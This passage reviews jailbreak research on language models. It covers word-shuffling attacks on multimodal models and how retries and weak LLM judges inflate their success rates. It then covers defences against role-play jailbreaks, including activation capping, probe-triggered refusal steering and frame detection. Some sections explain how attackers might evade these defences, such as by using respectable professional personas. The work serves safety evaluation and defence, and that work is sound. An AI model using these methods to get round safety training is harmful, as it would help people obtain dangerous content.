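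This problem is less severe in languages that mark a word's role by its form. *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025) contrasts English and Chinese, which need a strict word order, with Hungarian, Japanese and Latin, which allow more freedom. In Latin, the noun endings would usually show whether the robot or the cat was painting, whatever the word order.

The request for a lemon cake is still clear after heavy shuffling, even in English, because it has no painter and painted to confuse, and "recipe", "lemon" and "cake" go together in only one sensible way. Many short requests are probably like this, but a longer request can contain details that depend on word order. "A lemon cake with honey but no sugar" and "a lemon cake with sugar but no honey" contain the same words, so a model could identify the kind of cake and still leave out the wrong ingredient.

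### How much meaning survives

Some tasks hardly depend on word order. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), models read a worked solution to a problem from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, and had to give the final answer. When all the words of the solution were shuffled, the models were right 62% to 90% of the time. When random words replaced the originals, accuracy fell to between 0% and 2.7%, about the same as with no solution.

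The paper also compared a model that had only been pretrained with a version also trained to follow instructions, and found nearly identical accuracy on shuffled solutions. If the same is true of shuffled requests, the ability to read them comes from pretraining, which fits the explanation that shuffling works through mismatched generalization. However, a worked solution often contains its answer, which a model might find without understanding how the steps connect, so the result is weak evidence that models can tell who does what in a shuffled sentence.

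Other tasks depend much more on word order. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) tested two multilingual BERT-like models, which predict hidden words from the words around them. Full scrambling brought their accuracy close to zero in every language tested. Some milder forms of scrambling reduced accuracy less in German than in English, which fits the idea that word endings help. This result doesn't contradict the one on mathematics, because these models are not chatbots and predicting one exact word is harder than understanding roughly what a sentence is about.

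Restoring a whole sentence is difficult too. *Language Re-generation* (2026) shows a model's attempts to rebuild a fully shuffled 30-word sentence at successive stages of training. An early attempt is fairly fluent but repeats itself and loses most of the content, while later ones keep more of the original words but remain jumbled. This is only one sentence from one model, but it illustrates why a fluency score would be a poor measure of recovery.

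### Rebuilding a fixed order

Scrambled sentences are hard to score because several orders may be correct. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with OrderProbe, a benchmark of 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Each has one conventional order and 23 wrong ones, which gives 81,489 scrambled inputs. An answer counts as a recovery only if all four characters are in the right order. The team also scored each model's explanations of the expressions from 0 to 1 by how similar they were to reference meanings.

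Twelve models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, recovered 21.0% of the expressions on average with a basic prompt. The best reached 31.1%. Native or highly proficient speakers did much better on a sample of the same inputs.

| Script | People | Average of 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 88.6% | 25.2% |
| Traditional Chinese | 84.1% | 20.3% |
| Japanese | 72.8% | 19.7% |
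| Korean | 46.5% | 5.7% |

Chinese characters usually have their own meaning, while Korean syllable blocks often do not. This probably explains why both people and models did worst in Korean. English words usually have their own meaning too, so shuffled English should be closer to the easier cases.

The models' low average score of 21% partly reflects the prompt, and is closer to what they do without being told to unscramble the text than to what they can do. Kang and colleagues state that the models had to give both the restored expression and its meaning, but the basic prompt printed in the paper asks only for the meaning and doesn't mention that the characters are out of order. When a prompt asked only for the restored expression, recovery rose to 43.5% on a sample of 200 inputs. A prompt that told the models to work out the likely order step by step raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 20.1%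 to 62.2%, but lowered the small Qwen3-8B's score from 15.8% to 12.6%.

Recovery was also more common when more of the original order remained. Among expressions that a model could explain well in their normal order, it recovered 18.4% when no neighbouring characters were still together, 28.8% when one pair was, and 40.2% when two pairs were.

Models also did better with familiar expressions. In a separate comparison, they recovered 30.4% of real expressions but only 16.8% of similarly built invented ones. An unusual request is more like the invented expressions, since the model can't recall it.

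### Gist and exact order

Kang and colleagues interpret their results as a gap between understanding and reconstruction, in which models often explain an expression correctly but fail to put it in order. This does happen, but their scores suggest that scrambling also badly impaired understanding. The average score for explanations fell from about 0.83 for expressions in normal order to 0.46 for scrambled ones. In a check of the scoring method, correct explanations paired with a wrong order scored 0.78 on average, and literal misreadings scored 0.44. The average explanation of a scrambled expression therefore scored about the same as a literal misreading, although that average may combine good and bad answers.

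One OrderProbe idiom, for example, describes a woman of extraordinary beauty, but its characters mean "topple", "state", "topple" and "city". Given the scrambled characters, Qwen3-8B sensibly combined their literal meanings and explained that states and cities had been destroyed. Unlike idioms, most requests mean roughly what their words suggest, so OrderProbe probably underestimates how well models grasp the gist of shuffled requests.

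To help with a harmful request that has been shuffled, a model has to identify the action, its object and the important details, but it doesn't need to be able to reproduce the original sentence word for word. Falcon-180B and Llama 2-70B used scrambled passages that they could not restore. A model that scores poorly at restoring scrambled text may therefore still be vulnerable to shuffling, and a filter that rewrites a shuffled request before screening it only needs to preserve the meaning.

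A model that recognises the topic of a scrambled request but gets the roles or conditions wrong may answer a different and possibly harmless question. A phrase-matching judge would still count that answer as a successful jailbreak.

A suitable control for an experiment on shuffling would be harmless requests that match the harmful ones in length, structure and degree of shuffling. The experimenter could ask the model to restate each request in its own words and have people check whether it got the action, the object and the details right. Some requests should have two plausible readings, like the robot and the cat, to show whether the model recovered the meaning or only guessed the more likely one.

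## The word-shuffling experiment of 2025 and its later test

Studies of scrambled news reports, idioms and mathematics do not show whether a model that can read a shuffled request will also refuse it. Zhao, Duan and colleagues tested this on multimodal models in *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models via Shuffle Inconsistency* (2025). Shuffled requests drew more harmful answers than requests in normal order, and they called the gap between understanding a shuffled request and refusing it "Shuffle Inconsistency". The effect seems real for some of the models they tested, but their headline figures exaggerate it, mainly because shuffled requests had more chances to succeed.

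### The first experiment

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *MM-SafetyBench*, had GPT-4 write 1,680 questions on 13 subjects. Zhao's first experiment used the 97 about illegal activity.

In this benchmark, the key phrase of each question moves from the text into an image. For a question about baking a lemon cake, the text would only ask how to bake what the picture shows, and the picture would contain a lemon cake, the printed words "lemon cake" or both. Moving the phrase is already an attack in itself. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, Liu and colleagues measured a success rate of 5% for the illegal-activity questions as plain text, 23% with a generated picture and 79% with the phrase printed as an image. The texts that Zhao's team shuffled therefore often contained no harmful words, and their experiment compares two versions of an image attack.

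The four models were the open models LLaVA-NEXT and InternVL-2 and the closed models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. ChatGPT-3.5 scored each answer from 1 for a refusal to 5 for complete compliance with the harmful request. When the team shuffled the text, the average score rose from 2.48 to 3.32 for LLaVA-NEXT and from 1.65 to 3.38 for InternVL-2. It also rose for both closed models. In a separate test, rearranging pieces of the picture raised the four models' scores by 0.52 to 1.21 points.

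Pictures evidently accompanied the shuffled texts too, since LLaVA-NEXT's starting score of 2.48 reappears in a later table as its score for unshuffled text with a generated picture. InternVL-2's starting score of 1.65 appears there as 1.56, perhaps because someone swapped two digits.

Zhao and colleagues use this one score as evidence of both understanding and safety. A model that fully complies with a shuffled harmful request must have understood it and failed to refuse. A low score is ambiguous, because the model may have refused or been confused. The team did not ask the models to restate the requests, so the experiment doesn't measure understanding separately.

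### Other changes to the text, and the hidden states

The team also tried five other changes to the text: replacing, inserting or deleting words at random, substituting synonyms, and adding punctuation. All five raised the scores, but less than shuffling did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the other changes either destroy too much of the meaning or leave the request so similar to the original that the model still refuses it.

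That explanation is plausible, and the general result fits mismatched generalization. The ranking is less certain because the paper doesn't report how many tries each of the other changes had, so shuffling's lead could partly come from extra tries.

To look for a cause inside the model, the team plotted InternVL-2's hidden states for the original and shuffled requests. Each hidden state is a long list of numbers, which they reduced to two with principal component analysis, a method that keeps the directions in which the states vary most. The two groups of points overlapped in the early layers and separated in the deeper ones. The team took this as confirmation that the model understands both versions but reacts to them differently.

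The plots are weak evidence for that. They show that the model represents ordered and shuffled text differently in its later layers, but it might do the same with harmless text, such as a recipe. Comparing them with plots for harmless requests in both orders would show whether the separation is related to safety.

### Three tries against one

Shuffling is random, so Zhao and colleagues shuffled each text three times and reported the highest score. They don't say whether the unshuffled text also had three tries. Its score for LLaVA-NEXT matches the baseline in the later table, which suggests they ran it once and used the result in both places.

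A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model has a 20% chance on every try of giving a fully harmful answer, scored 5, and otherwise refuses, scored 1, however the request is worded.

| Tries per request | Requests with at least one harmful answer | Average of the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.80 |
| 3 | 49% | 2.95 |
| 10 | 89% | 4.57 |

If the plain request were tried once and the shuffled request three times, shuffling would appear to raise the score by more than a point even if it had no effect.

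The real scores allow a rough check of whether extra tries could explain the result. Let m be the average score from one try. If tries are independent, the average of the highest of three scores can be at most

1 + 4 × [1 − (1 − (m − 1)/4)³].

The average reaches this limit when every answer scores either 1 or 5 and all requests are equally likely to get a 5, as in the invented example. For LLaVA-NEXT, m is 2.48 and the limit is 4.00, well above the 3.32 the team measured with shuffled text, so extra tries alone could explain the whole increase. For InternVL-2, the limit is 2.65, but the team measured 3.38. That gap seems too large to be due to chance, even with only 97 requests, so something other than the extra tries must have contributed.

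Repetition raises a real success rate more when the successes are spread over many requests. If a model always answers the same 20 requests out of 100 and always refuses the rest, ten tries at each will still give 20%. Chouldechova and colleagues observed the effect of this spread in Llama 2. As they raised the randomness of its answers, the success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20% over most of the range, but the rate for the best of 49 answers climbed because more of the requests had gained a small chance of success.

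Like Nguyen and colleagues, the team repeated unaltered requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, sending each of 160 requests 50 times at a very high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers counted as a success. An earlier study with one answer per request had reported 31%. Many of the requests were not clearly harmful, so the increase is more informative than either figure.

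### Comparisons with equal numbers of tries

Zhao and colleagues also ran fairer comparisons, testing several versions of the attack on GPT-4o to find out what each part contributes. These tests used the 97 illegal-activity requests and generated pictures without printed phrases. The full attack repeatedly reshuffles the words and the pieces of the picture, has ChatGPT-3.5 score each answer, and stops at the first success (a score of 4 or 5) or after ten tries.

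| Text | Picture | Tries | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order | Intact | Probably 1 | 13.4% |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | 1 | 28.9% |
| In order | Shuffled | Up to 10 | 35.1% |
| Shuffled | Intact | Up to 10 | 67.0% |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | Up to 10 | 80.4% |

With one try per request, shuffling both the text and the picture raised successes from 13 to 28. Treating the two runs as independent samples gives a 95% range of roughly 4 to 27 percentage points for the increase. Most of the headline rate of 80.4% therefore depends on repeated tries. Doubling the limit from 10 to 20 tries added only one success, so shuffling seems to rarely affect the remaining requests.

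The best evidence for an effect of word order comes from comparing the third and fifth rows. The attack rearranged the picture in both, and the only planned difference was whether it also shuffled the text. Successes rose from 34 to 78. The paper doesn't give the number of tries for the third and fourth rows, but it describes them as versions of the full attack, so they presumably had the same limit. If so, repetition alone can't easily account for the difference of about 45 points.

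The team did not report a useful comparison, the success rate for ten tries with the original text and an intact picture. Since one try had a 13.4% success rate, the rate for ten could be anywhere from 13% to about 76%, depending on how the successes are distributed. It would probably be in the lower part of that range, since ten tries with the text in order and the picture rearranged reached only 35.1%.

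### Commercial models

The main tests ran the full attack on three benchmarks. In the versions of MM-SafetyBench and HADES used here, the picture includes a printed harmful phrase, while the 500 requests in SafeBench appear entirely as printed text in an image. The table shows the success rates of the benchmarks' own attacks, then the rates with shuffling and up to ten tries.

| Model | MM-SafetyBench | HADES | SafeBench |
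|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.8% → 68.6% | 5.3% → 60.5% | 11.8% → 59.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.5% → 47.2% | 0.4% → 10.3% | 29.4% → 48.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.1% → 71.3% | 4.0% → 65.5% | 50.6% → 80.2% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 33.0% → 68.6% | 10.3% → 82.7% | 43.4% → 76.8% |

If the first figure in each pair, p, comes from one try, ten independent tries of the same input could succeed at most 1 − (1 − p)^10 of the time. On HADES, this limit is 42% for GPT-4o, 4% for Claude, 34% for Gemini and 66% for Qwen, and the rates with shuffling exceeded it for all four models. On the other two benchmarks, none of the overall rates exceeds its limit, so repetition alone could explain those averages.

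Extra tries alone cannot explain some of the results for individual subjects. On the illegal-activity part of MM-SafetyBench, the attack's success rate against GPT-4o rose from 3.1% to 92.8% with shuffling, while ten tries of the unshuffled input could have produced at most 27%. This test used the same 97 requests as the smaller comparisons, but with the key phrase printed under the picture. Adding the phrase lowered the success rate from 13.4% to 3.1% when the text was in order, and raised it from 80.4% to 92.8% when the text was shuffled. Stating the topic clearly seems to have helped GPT-4o recognise what to refuse in the first case and what to answer in the second. This fits the idea of Shuffle Inconsistency better than the average scores do.

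On MM-SafetyBench and HADES, the attack rearranged only the picture and left the harmful phrase printed below it intact. Any model that can read printed text could use that phrase, so the models had less to reconstruct than the term "shuffled harmful instruction" implies.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the attack best on HADES, a benchmark whose texts contain openly violent or abusive words. Zhao and colleagues guess that an external filter may have caught these words. If so, moving the revealing phrase into the image helped the attack on the other benchmarks.

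### What ChatGPT-3.5 counted as harmful

ChatGPT-3.5, which judged the answers, was already an old model by 2025, and the paper reports no comparison of its scores with human ratings. The team cites earlier work to support using GPT models as judges, but the answers they published raise doubts about ChatGPT-3.5 in that role.

Under the scoring rules, a 5 requires the model to fulfil the request completely and ignore the usage policy. In one example from HADES, Claude 3.5 Sonnet describes a picture of a dark room with computer screens and maps, and explains how each detail suggests a cyberattack. The answer gives no instructions for carrying out an attack, yet it scored 5. Another answer that scored 5 includes a full paragraph on how to protect voting machines. A score of 4 also counts as a success, even though it does not require the answer to fulfil the request directly.

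The judge's instructions have placeholders for the user's request and the model's answer, but not for the picture. The paper doesn't specify whether the judge received MM-SafetyBench's original question or the version without its key phrase. With the second version, the judge would have had to infer the full request from the answer, and could have mistaken a description of a criminal scene for compliance.

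Mistakes of this kind would bias the comparison if shuffled requests cause more of them. Chouldechova and colleagues express the general problem as

measured success rate = t × a + f × (1 − a),

where a is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, a judge is right about 80% of the answers from each of two systems, both with a true success rate of 50%. It still reports 46% for one and 60% for the other because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. A model that is unsure what a shuffled sentence asks for may well describe the picture instead, which would increase f.

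Repeated tries also make false successes more likely. If a judge wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes, independently each time, ten failed tries will produce at least one false success about 40% of the time. The attack is especially vulnerable to such errors because ChatGPT-3.5's judgments determine both when it stops and the final result. A separate judge for the final result would help, though perhaps not much if it resembles the first. In Chouldechova and colleagues' experiment, choosing the best answer with a separate but similarly trained model reduced the success rate only modestly.

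### Newer models in 2026

*Conceal, Reconstruct, Jailbreak* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used Zhao's shuffling method as a baseline on 19 newer multimodal models. It took the 750 requests in HADES, which Hu and colleagues also used for their game with scrambled images, and shuffled each request in five random ways. It reports both the share of requests for which any of the five tries succeeded and the average success rate per try. The original HADES attack, which does not shuffle, had one try.

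The table gives results for ten of the models, with HarmBench's classifier as the judge.

| Model | Unshuffled, one try | Shuffled, average per try | Shuffled, any of five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 1.7% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.7% | 2.3% | 6.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.3% | 23.3% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 42.1% | 43.7% | 74.1% |
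| Kimi K2.5 | 3.3% | 6.6% | 15.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 25.5% | 14.1% | 36.4% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 46.3% | 30.8% | 64.4% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 19.5% | 11.3% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

Shuffling appears more effective than the unshuffled attack on all 19 models if any success in five tries counts, but its average success rate per try was higher on only eight. Across the 19 models, the unshuffled attack succeeded on 13.1% of requests on average, one shuffled try on 10.5%, and five shuffled tries on 23.4%. For most of the models, then, the apparent advantage of shuffling came from having more tries.

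An attacker can try five times, so the higher figures still describe a real risk, but they can't show that shuffling caused it. An attacker could also repeat the unshuffled request. However, Reza and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero, so in their tests repeating it would mostly have produced the same answer. Shuffling gave each try a different input and therefore another chance.

The paper is also unclear about which images were used in the comparison with the unshuffled attack. One passage states that only the HADES attack used the benchmark's specially prepared images, but another implies that the shuffling baseline used them too. If the images differed, the gap between the first two columns is not due to word order alone. The gap also depends on the judge. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, one shuffled try on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite succeeded 55.8% of the time, ten points more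 than the unshuffled attack. With HarmBench's classifier, the difference was less than two points.

Some developers' newer models seem much harder to attack in this way. Zhao's team reported 60.5% for GPT-4o, compared with 6.0% for GPT-5.4-mini on the same requests in 2026. The figures for Qwen were 82.7% for Qwen-VL-Max and 0.9% for Qwen3.5-35B. The older tests allowed twice as many tries and used a weaker judge, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large fall. The two Gemini models show no comparable improvement over the 65.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. All five closed models in the 2026 test are smaller, cheaper versions, so the results don't show how the same companies' most capable models would respond.

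### Hiding a request while keeping it readable

Reza and colleagues explain these differences by a tradeoff between concealment and recovery. The alteration must hide a request's purpose well enough to avoid a refusal, but still let the model recover what the user wants.

The researchers tested how well models could restore altered requests. A judge model gave two points if the action, target and purpose survived, one if something important was missing, and none if the restoration failed or changed the meaning. Shuffled requests earned 53% of the possible points. Requests split into three smaller questions earned 96%, and requests with all their letters in reverse order earned 7%.

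To measure how well each alteration concealed a request, the researchers compared the altered version with the original using CLIP, a model that represents texts and images as lists of numbers. Shuffled requests had a cosine similarity of 0.86 to the originals, about the same as split requests, while reversed requests had a similarity of 0.67. The guard model WildGuard flagged 71% of the shuffled requests as harmful and 2% of the reversed ones.

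By these measures, shuffling is a poor compromise for an attacker, because it loses about half the points for meaning and leaves most of the signs of harm visible. This may help explain its weak results on many of the newer models. However, the models in these tests were told that the words were out of order, a hint that a shuffled request alone does not give, and were asked for the exact wording, which an attack does not require.

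The balance also depends on the model. The open models the team used to measure recovery, from the Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5 families, could rarely restore reversed letters. But an attack that reverses letters succeeded on 83% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash with one try each. That attack includes a step that helps the model recover the text, and Gemini may also be better at reading reversed text.

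A model can get better at reading scrambled requests without becoming less safe. In the InternVL3.5 family, larger models were better at restoring altered text, but the shuffling attack's success rate over five tries fell from 64% for the smallest model to 29% for the largest. The unshuffled attack also became less successful, so the larger models seem to have been better at refusing in general. In the older InternVL-2 family, Zhao's team had found success rates of 70% to 71% at all three sizes they tested.

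Zhao's results show that a picture can be cut too finely for the model to read. Using very small pieces reduced the success rate on GPT-4o to 65%, slightly below the 67% with an intact picture. Zhao found no such limit for words. Shuffling succeeded on 80% of requests when the words could move anywhere, compared with 61% when they could move only within groups of three. However, the texts were short and mostly generic, and the picture supplied the topic, so longer requests might still become unreadable when shuffled.

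### Text-only models

A literature search found no experiment that isolates the effect of word order on text-only models, although one may exist. Reza and colleagues included a text-only baseline, but it reverses letters instead of shuffling words. When they repeated part of their study with requests from AdvBench, they left out the shuffling method because the images it needed were not available.

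The result for text-only models is hard to predict from the multimodal results. Without a picture, the text has to contain the whole request, including every harmful word, which should make a refusal more likely. The model would also have to work out the topic from the scrambled words alone. But safety training may cover scrambled text no better in text-only models than in multimodal ones, and GPT-4 could already read much worse scrambling in 2023.

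In a simple, direct test, researchers could send each AdvBench or HarmBench request to a model ten times in its original word order and ten times in different shuffled orders, with the same randomness setting and no image. They could then compare how often each condition succeeded on a single try and at least once in ten tries, and have people check a sample of answers from both conditions without knowing which condition each came from.

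## Defences inside the model against role-play

If a model often detects the harm in a role-play request and answers anyway, a defence has to change how the model responds to the harm it detects. Such a change can easily make the model refuse too much, as when one of Chowdhury and colleagues' edits made Gemma refuse most harmless requests as well. A good defence has to reduce harmful answers, let the model keep answering harmless requests, and still work once attackers know about it. Researchers have rarely tested the same defence for all three.

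### Keeping the model near its usual character

Even when nobody asks a model to play a character, it answers as one, a polite helper that developers create by training the model after pretraining. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) call this character the Assistant in *The Assistant Axis*. They looked for a direction in the hidden states of three open models (Gemma 2-27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B) that separates the Assistant from other characters.

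The team drew up 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a ghost, and wrote five instructions for each. Under every instruction, the model answered 240 questions that should bring out differences of character, such as what it thinks of people who take credit for others' work. A judge model identified the answers that fully took up the role, and the team averaged the hidden states over those answers to get a list of numbers for each role. They did the same for answers in which the model behaved normally. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two:

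v = (average state as the Assistant) − (average state over the other roles).

A separate analysis suggests that this direction is important, and not just a difference that any two groups of answers would show. The team used principal component analysis to find the direction in which the roles varied most. In all three models, this second direction ran from figures such as bards and ghosts to figures such as reviewers and consultants. The Assistant lay almost at the consultants' end, although the team had not used its hidden states to find the direction.

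Lu and colleagues then used the axis for a defence called activation capping. It sets a minimum, τ, for how far a hidden state h must lie towards the Assistant end:

h′ = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0),

where v is scaled to length 1. If h · v is already above τ, the formula changes nothing. If it is below, the formula moves the hidden state along the axis until it reaches τ and leaves everything at right angles to the axis alone. For an invented example with two numbers, let v = (0.6, 0.8), τ = 5 and h = (1, 3). Then h · v is 3, which is 2 too low, so capping adds 2v and gives (2.2, 4.6). A state of (6, 5) has h · v = 7.6 and stays as it is.

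The most effective setting capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 at every token, with the threshold τ set to roughly the average value for the Assistant's own answers. Many ordinary answers must fall a little below that average, so capping also makes small changes when nobody is attempting a jailbreak.

The test used 1,100 combinations of character and question from prompts that GPT-4 wrote for Shah and colleagues in 2023. These prompts still worked on the three open models, which gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. The judge model agreed with a human rater on 91.6% of a sample of 200 answers.

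Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama. Applied to the range of rates above, that would leave about 26% to 35% of answers harmful, so capping is a partial defence. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold by comparing results on these same tests, so the reduction would probably be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

Some of this reduction concerns a character's opinions rather than practical help. In one of Lu's examples, Llama plays an author who wants women to be subjugated and recommends keeping them out of political power. After steering towards the Assistant, it suggests education and training programmes. That is a better answer, but the model did not have to withhold any dangerous information to give it. Other questions in the set ask for practical help, such as with ransomware, and the overall reduction covers both types of question. Capping may work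 better on opinions than on instructions.

### What capping could cost a writer

Capping did not lower the models' overall results on four standard tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Steering towards the Assistant raised refusals only slightly. The model usually still discussed the subject but gave a harmless answer, which for most users is better than a refusal.

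Capping seems most likely to harm a model's ability to play a character, and none of the four tests involves doing that. Lu and colleagues found that requests to write in a particular voice were among the ordinary messages that moved the models away from the Assistant, although conversations about writing stayed within the Assistant's normal range on average. In one conversation, a capped Qwen still played a broker of inside information but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. So capping doesn't always end the role-play, but one conversation is little evidence of how good the fiction would be.

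The axis also measures distance from the Assistant, not harmfulness. In another experiment, the team gave Qwen a role and an unrelated question, then asked one of 440 harmful questions. Roles further from the Assistant tended to lead to more harmful answers, but the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers. Qin and colleagues found a similar contrast between moral paragons and villains. A cap would restrict the angel about as much as the demon, though restricting the angel would prevent much less harm.

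This also suggests that an attacker who knew about the cap might get around it by using respectable characters. Analysts, researchers and consultants lie near the Assistant's end of the axis, and Chowdhury and colleagues removed most refusals with characters of that kind, such as an academic threat analyst. If those prompts leave the model close to the Assistant, capping would hardly change its answers. This is only an inference, because Lu and colleagues tested prompts that Shah's team had written years before the defence existed.

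Capping also requires access to a model's hidden states, so only the developer can add it to a closed model. The three models were not among the most capable of their time, and none reasoned at length before answering.

### Strengthening refusal after a warning

Another approach adds the refusal direction to the model's hidden states without changing the character the model is playing. This normally makes the model refuse harmless requests too, so *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) adds the direction only after a detector has classified the request as harmful.

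The detector is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight learned from examples and adds up the results. The examples include harmful and harmless requests, both with and without jailbreak templates. If only harmful requests appeared in templates, the probe could learn to detect the template, so including harmless requests in templates means it has to use something about the request itself.

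If the probe's estimate exceeds a threshold, the system changes the output y of selected layers for the whole answer:

y′ = y + αû,

where û is the refusal direction scaled to length 1 and α is the strength. Otherwise the model runs normally. The decision applies to the whole prompt for a practical reason. The first words of an answer to a flagged prompt also look harmful to the probe, so a system that decided again at every token would keep triggering itself and drift towards refusing everything.

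Bosco and Srinivasan mainly wanted to know whether the refusal direction exists in models with different designs. Most language models are transformers, which use attention to compare each token with earlier ones. Falcon-Mamba-7B instead carries forward a running summary of the text. A refusal direction from a transformer still worked in Falcon-Mamba after a rotation that lined up the two models' hidden states. The researchers had to calculate the direction from each layer's new output, before the model adds it to the total that it passes on, because directions calculated from that total produced broken text.

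On Falcon-Mamba, the defence cut the success rate of one attack from 98.0% to 5.0%. That attack dictates the opening words of the answer, so the figure does not measure protection against role-play. The researchers' set of attacks also includes DAN and a fictional frame, and a developer concerned with role-play would need to look at those separately. Llama Guard 3 judged the answers, and two human raters agreed with it 94.8% of the time. Its few errors made the attacks look more successful than they were.

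An attacker who knew about this defence used a search program to adjust a string of text at the end of each request while the defence was running. On Falcon-Mamba, the probe still flagged all 100 prompts, and the attack succeeded 1.0% of the time, compared with 15.0% without the defence. The same method weakened the probe on a transformer, so the Falcon-Mamba result may not carry over to most chatbots, which are transformers. The search also produces unusual strings, so it doesn't test the probe against a person who rewrites the scene in ordinary language.

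Bosco and Srinivasan compared their method with a much simpler one that uses the same probe but replaces the answer with a fixed refusal. The simpler method worked just as well, so the protection comes from the probe, and steering the hidden states adds nothing to it. They say this themselves and present the steering as evidence about how refusal works.

The cost then depends almost entirely on false alarms. The main test for these was XSTest, which includes harmless requests with alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. A probe trained without XSTest's hardest category ranked a harmful request above a harmless one only 78% of the time (50% would be chance), while a probe that had seen similar examples did this almost perfectly. Fiction could easily be another unfamiliar category, since a harmless request for a murder scene can contain many alarming words.

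### Separating the goal from its framing

A detector could also look for the role-play itself. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt as a goal combined with a framing. The idea comes from research on how people respond when the same fact is worded differently, as in "90% survival" and "10% mortality". In the lemon-cake example, the recipe is the goal and Marta's ship is the framing.

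A prompt's goal and its framing are mixed together in a model's hidden states, so the team built a set of 6,269 prompts to train a small network to separate them. GPT-4.1 put the same goal into many framings and the same framing around many goals. The network learned to turn each hidden state into two shorter lists of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing. Training made the goal lists more similar when two prompts shared a goal, and the framing lists more similar when they shared a framing. It also penalised overlap between the two lists and required them to contain enough information to rebuild the original hidden state.

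The separation between goal and framing is incomplete. With Llama 3-8B, the goal accounted for 37% of the variation in the goal list and the framing for 18%. In the framing list, the framing accounted for 22% and the goal for 18%. Farzam and colleagues deliberately allow some overlap, because a coherent prompt can't combine every goal with every framing. But a detector that uses Llama 3's framing list reacts partly to the goal of the request.

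The detector, FrameShield, uses about 1,200 harmless prompts to measure how framings normally vary. It puts the numbers representing each framing on a common scale, finds the directions that account for 80% of the variation, and scores a new prompt by the squared length of the part outside those directions. If harmless prompts vary mainly in the first two of three numbers, a framing of (2, 1, 3) scores 3² = 9. FrameShield flags a prompt if its score exceeds a threshold that 95% of harmless prompts should stay below, so it wrongly flags about 5% of harmless prompts that resemble those 1,200.

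Farzam and colleagues tested FrameShield on eight open models and compared it with JBShield, an earlier detector that also uses hidden states. With the layer chosen separately for each model, FrameShield classified 74% to 94% of prompts correctly, against 59% to 75% for JBShield. These figures measure detection, so they don't show how much the detector would reduce harmful answers. The model may still refuse a prompt that the detector misses, and some flagged prompts might not have worked as jailbreaks anyway.

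A second comparison gives accuracies of 84% to 97% for FrameShield and 60% to 75% for Llama Guard, but it is hard to trust. For Llama 3, the accuracy and F1 scores (F1 combines missed attacks with false alarms) imply that fewer than one in five of FrameShield's test prompts were harmful, compared with more than half of Llama Guard's. Unless the team calculated F1 differently for each detector, it tested them on different mixes of prompts.

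FrameShield ignores the goal of a request as far as it can, so it can catch a familiar kind of framing around a new harmful request. For the same reason, it can also flag harmless fiction. One framing in the collection is a film script in which a character explains the steps of a plan, which is an everyday device for screenwriters. The network also produces a goal list, and a detector that used both the framing and the goal list might flag such a script only when the plan was harmful.

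An attacker who knew about FrameShield would try to make the framing look ordinary. The tests don't cover this, because the team asked GPT-4.1 for new framings similar to those of existing jailbreaks. Respectable professional characters might again be hard to detect.

### Services that sell characters

Some companies can't treat role-play as a warning sign, because characters are their product. *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* tested 16 popular services with 5,000 questions and found that 65.1% of answers were unsafe on average, compared with 17.7% for the baselines. Safety varied greatly between characters and was related to features such as their personality. A program using these features identified the less safe characters fairly well (F1 score 0.81 out of 1), so a service could at least give those characters more attention.

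Training a model to play a character can make it less safe. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 95 models to play one role each. The models became noticeably less safe, especially those playing villains. The researchers propose SaRFT, a training method that aims to teach the role while preserving safety.

*Stay in Character, Stay Safe* (Liao, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that requires no training and changes only the text the model receives. Developers can therefore use it with closed models and protect a new character without retraining the model. One language model plays the attacker and writes harmful requests suited to a particular character. Another plays the character, and a judge checks whether each answer is safe and true to the role.

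When an answer fails, the system adds to a collection of written advice. Some entries are general safety rules, and others explain how a particular character should decline. The system also rewrites the failed answer until the judge accepts it, then keeps the result as an example. For each new request, it adds the relevant rules and examples to the prompt. The attacker also keeps notes and changes its approach after an attack fails.

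The system aims to refuse in character. In the paper's example, someone asks for an undetectable poison. The musketeer D'Artagnan calls poison a coward's weapon, and the horror-film villain Freddy Krueger mocks the request as boring. The scene continues, but neither character gives the information.

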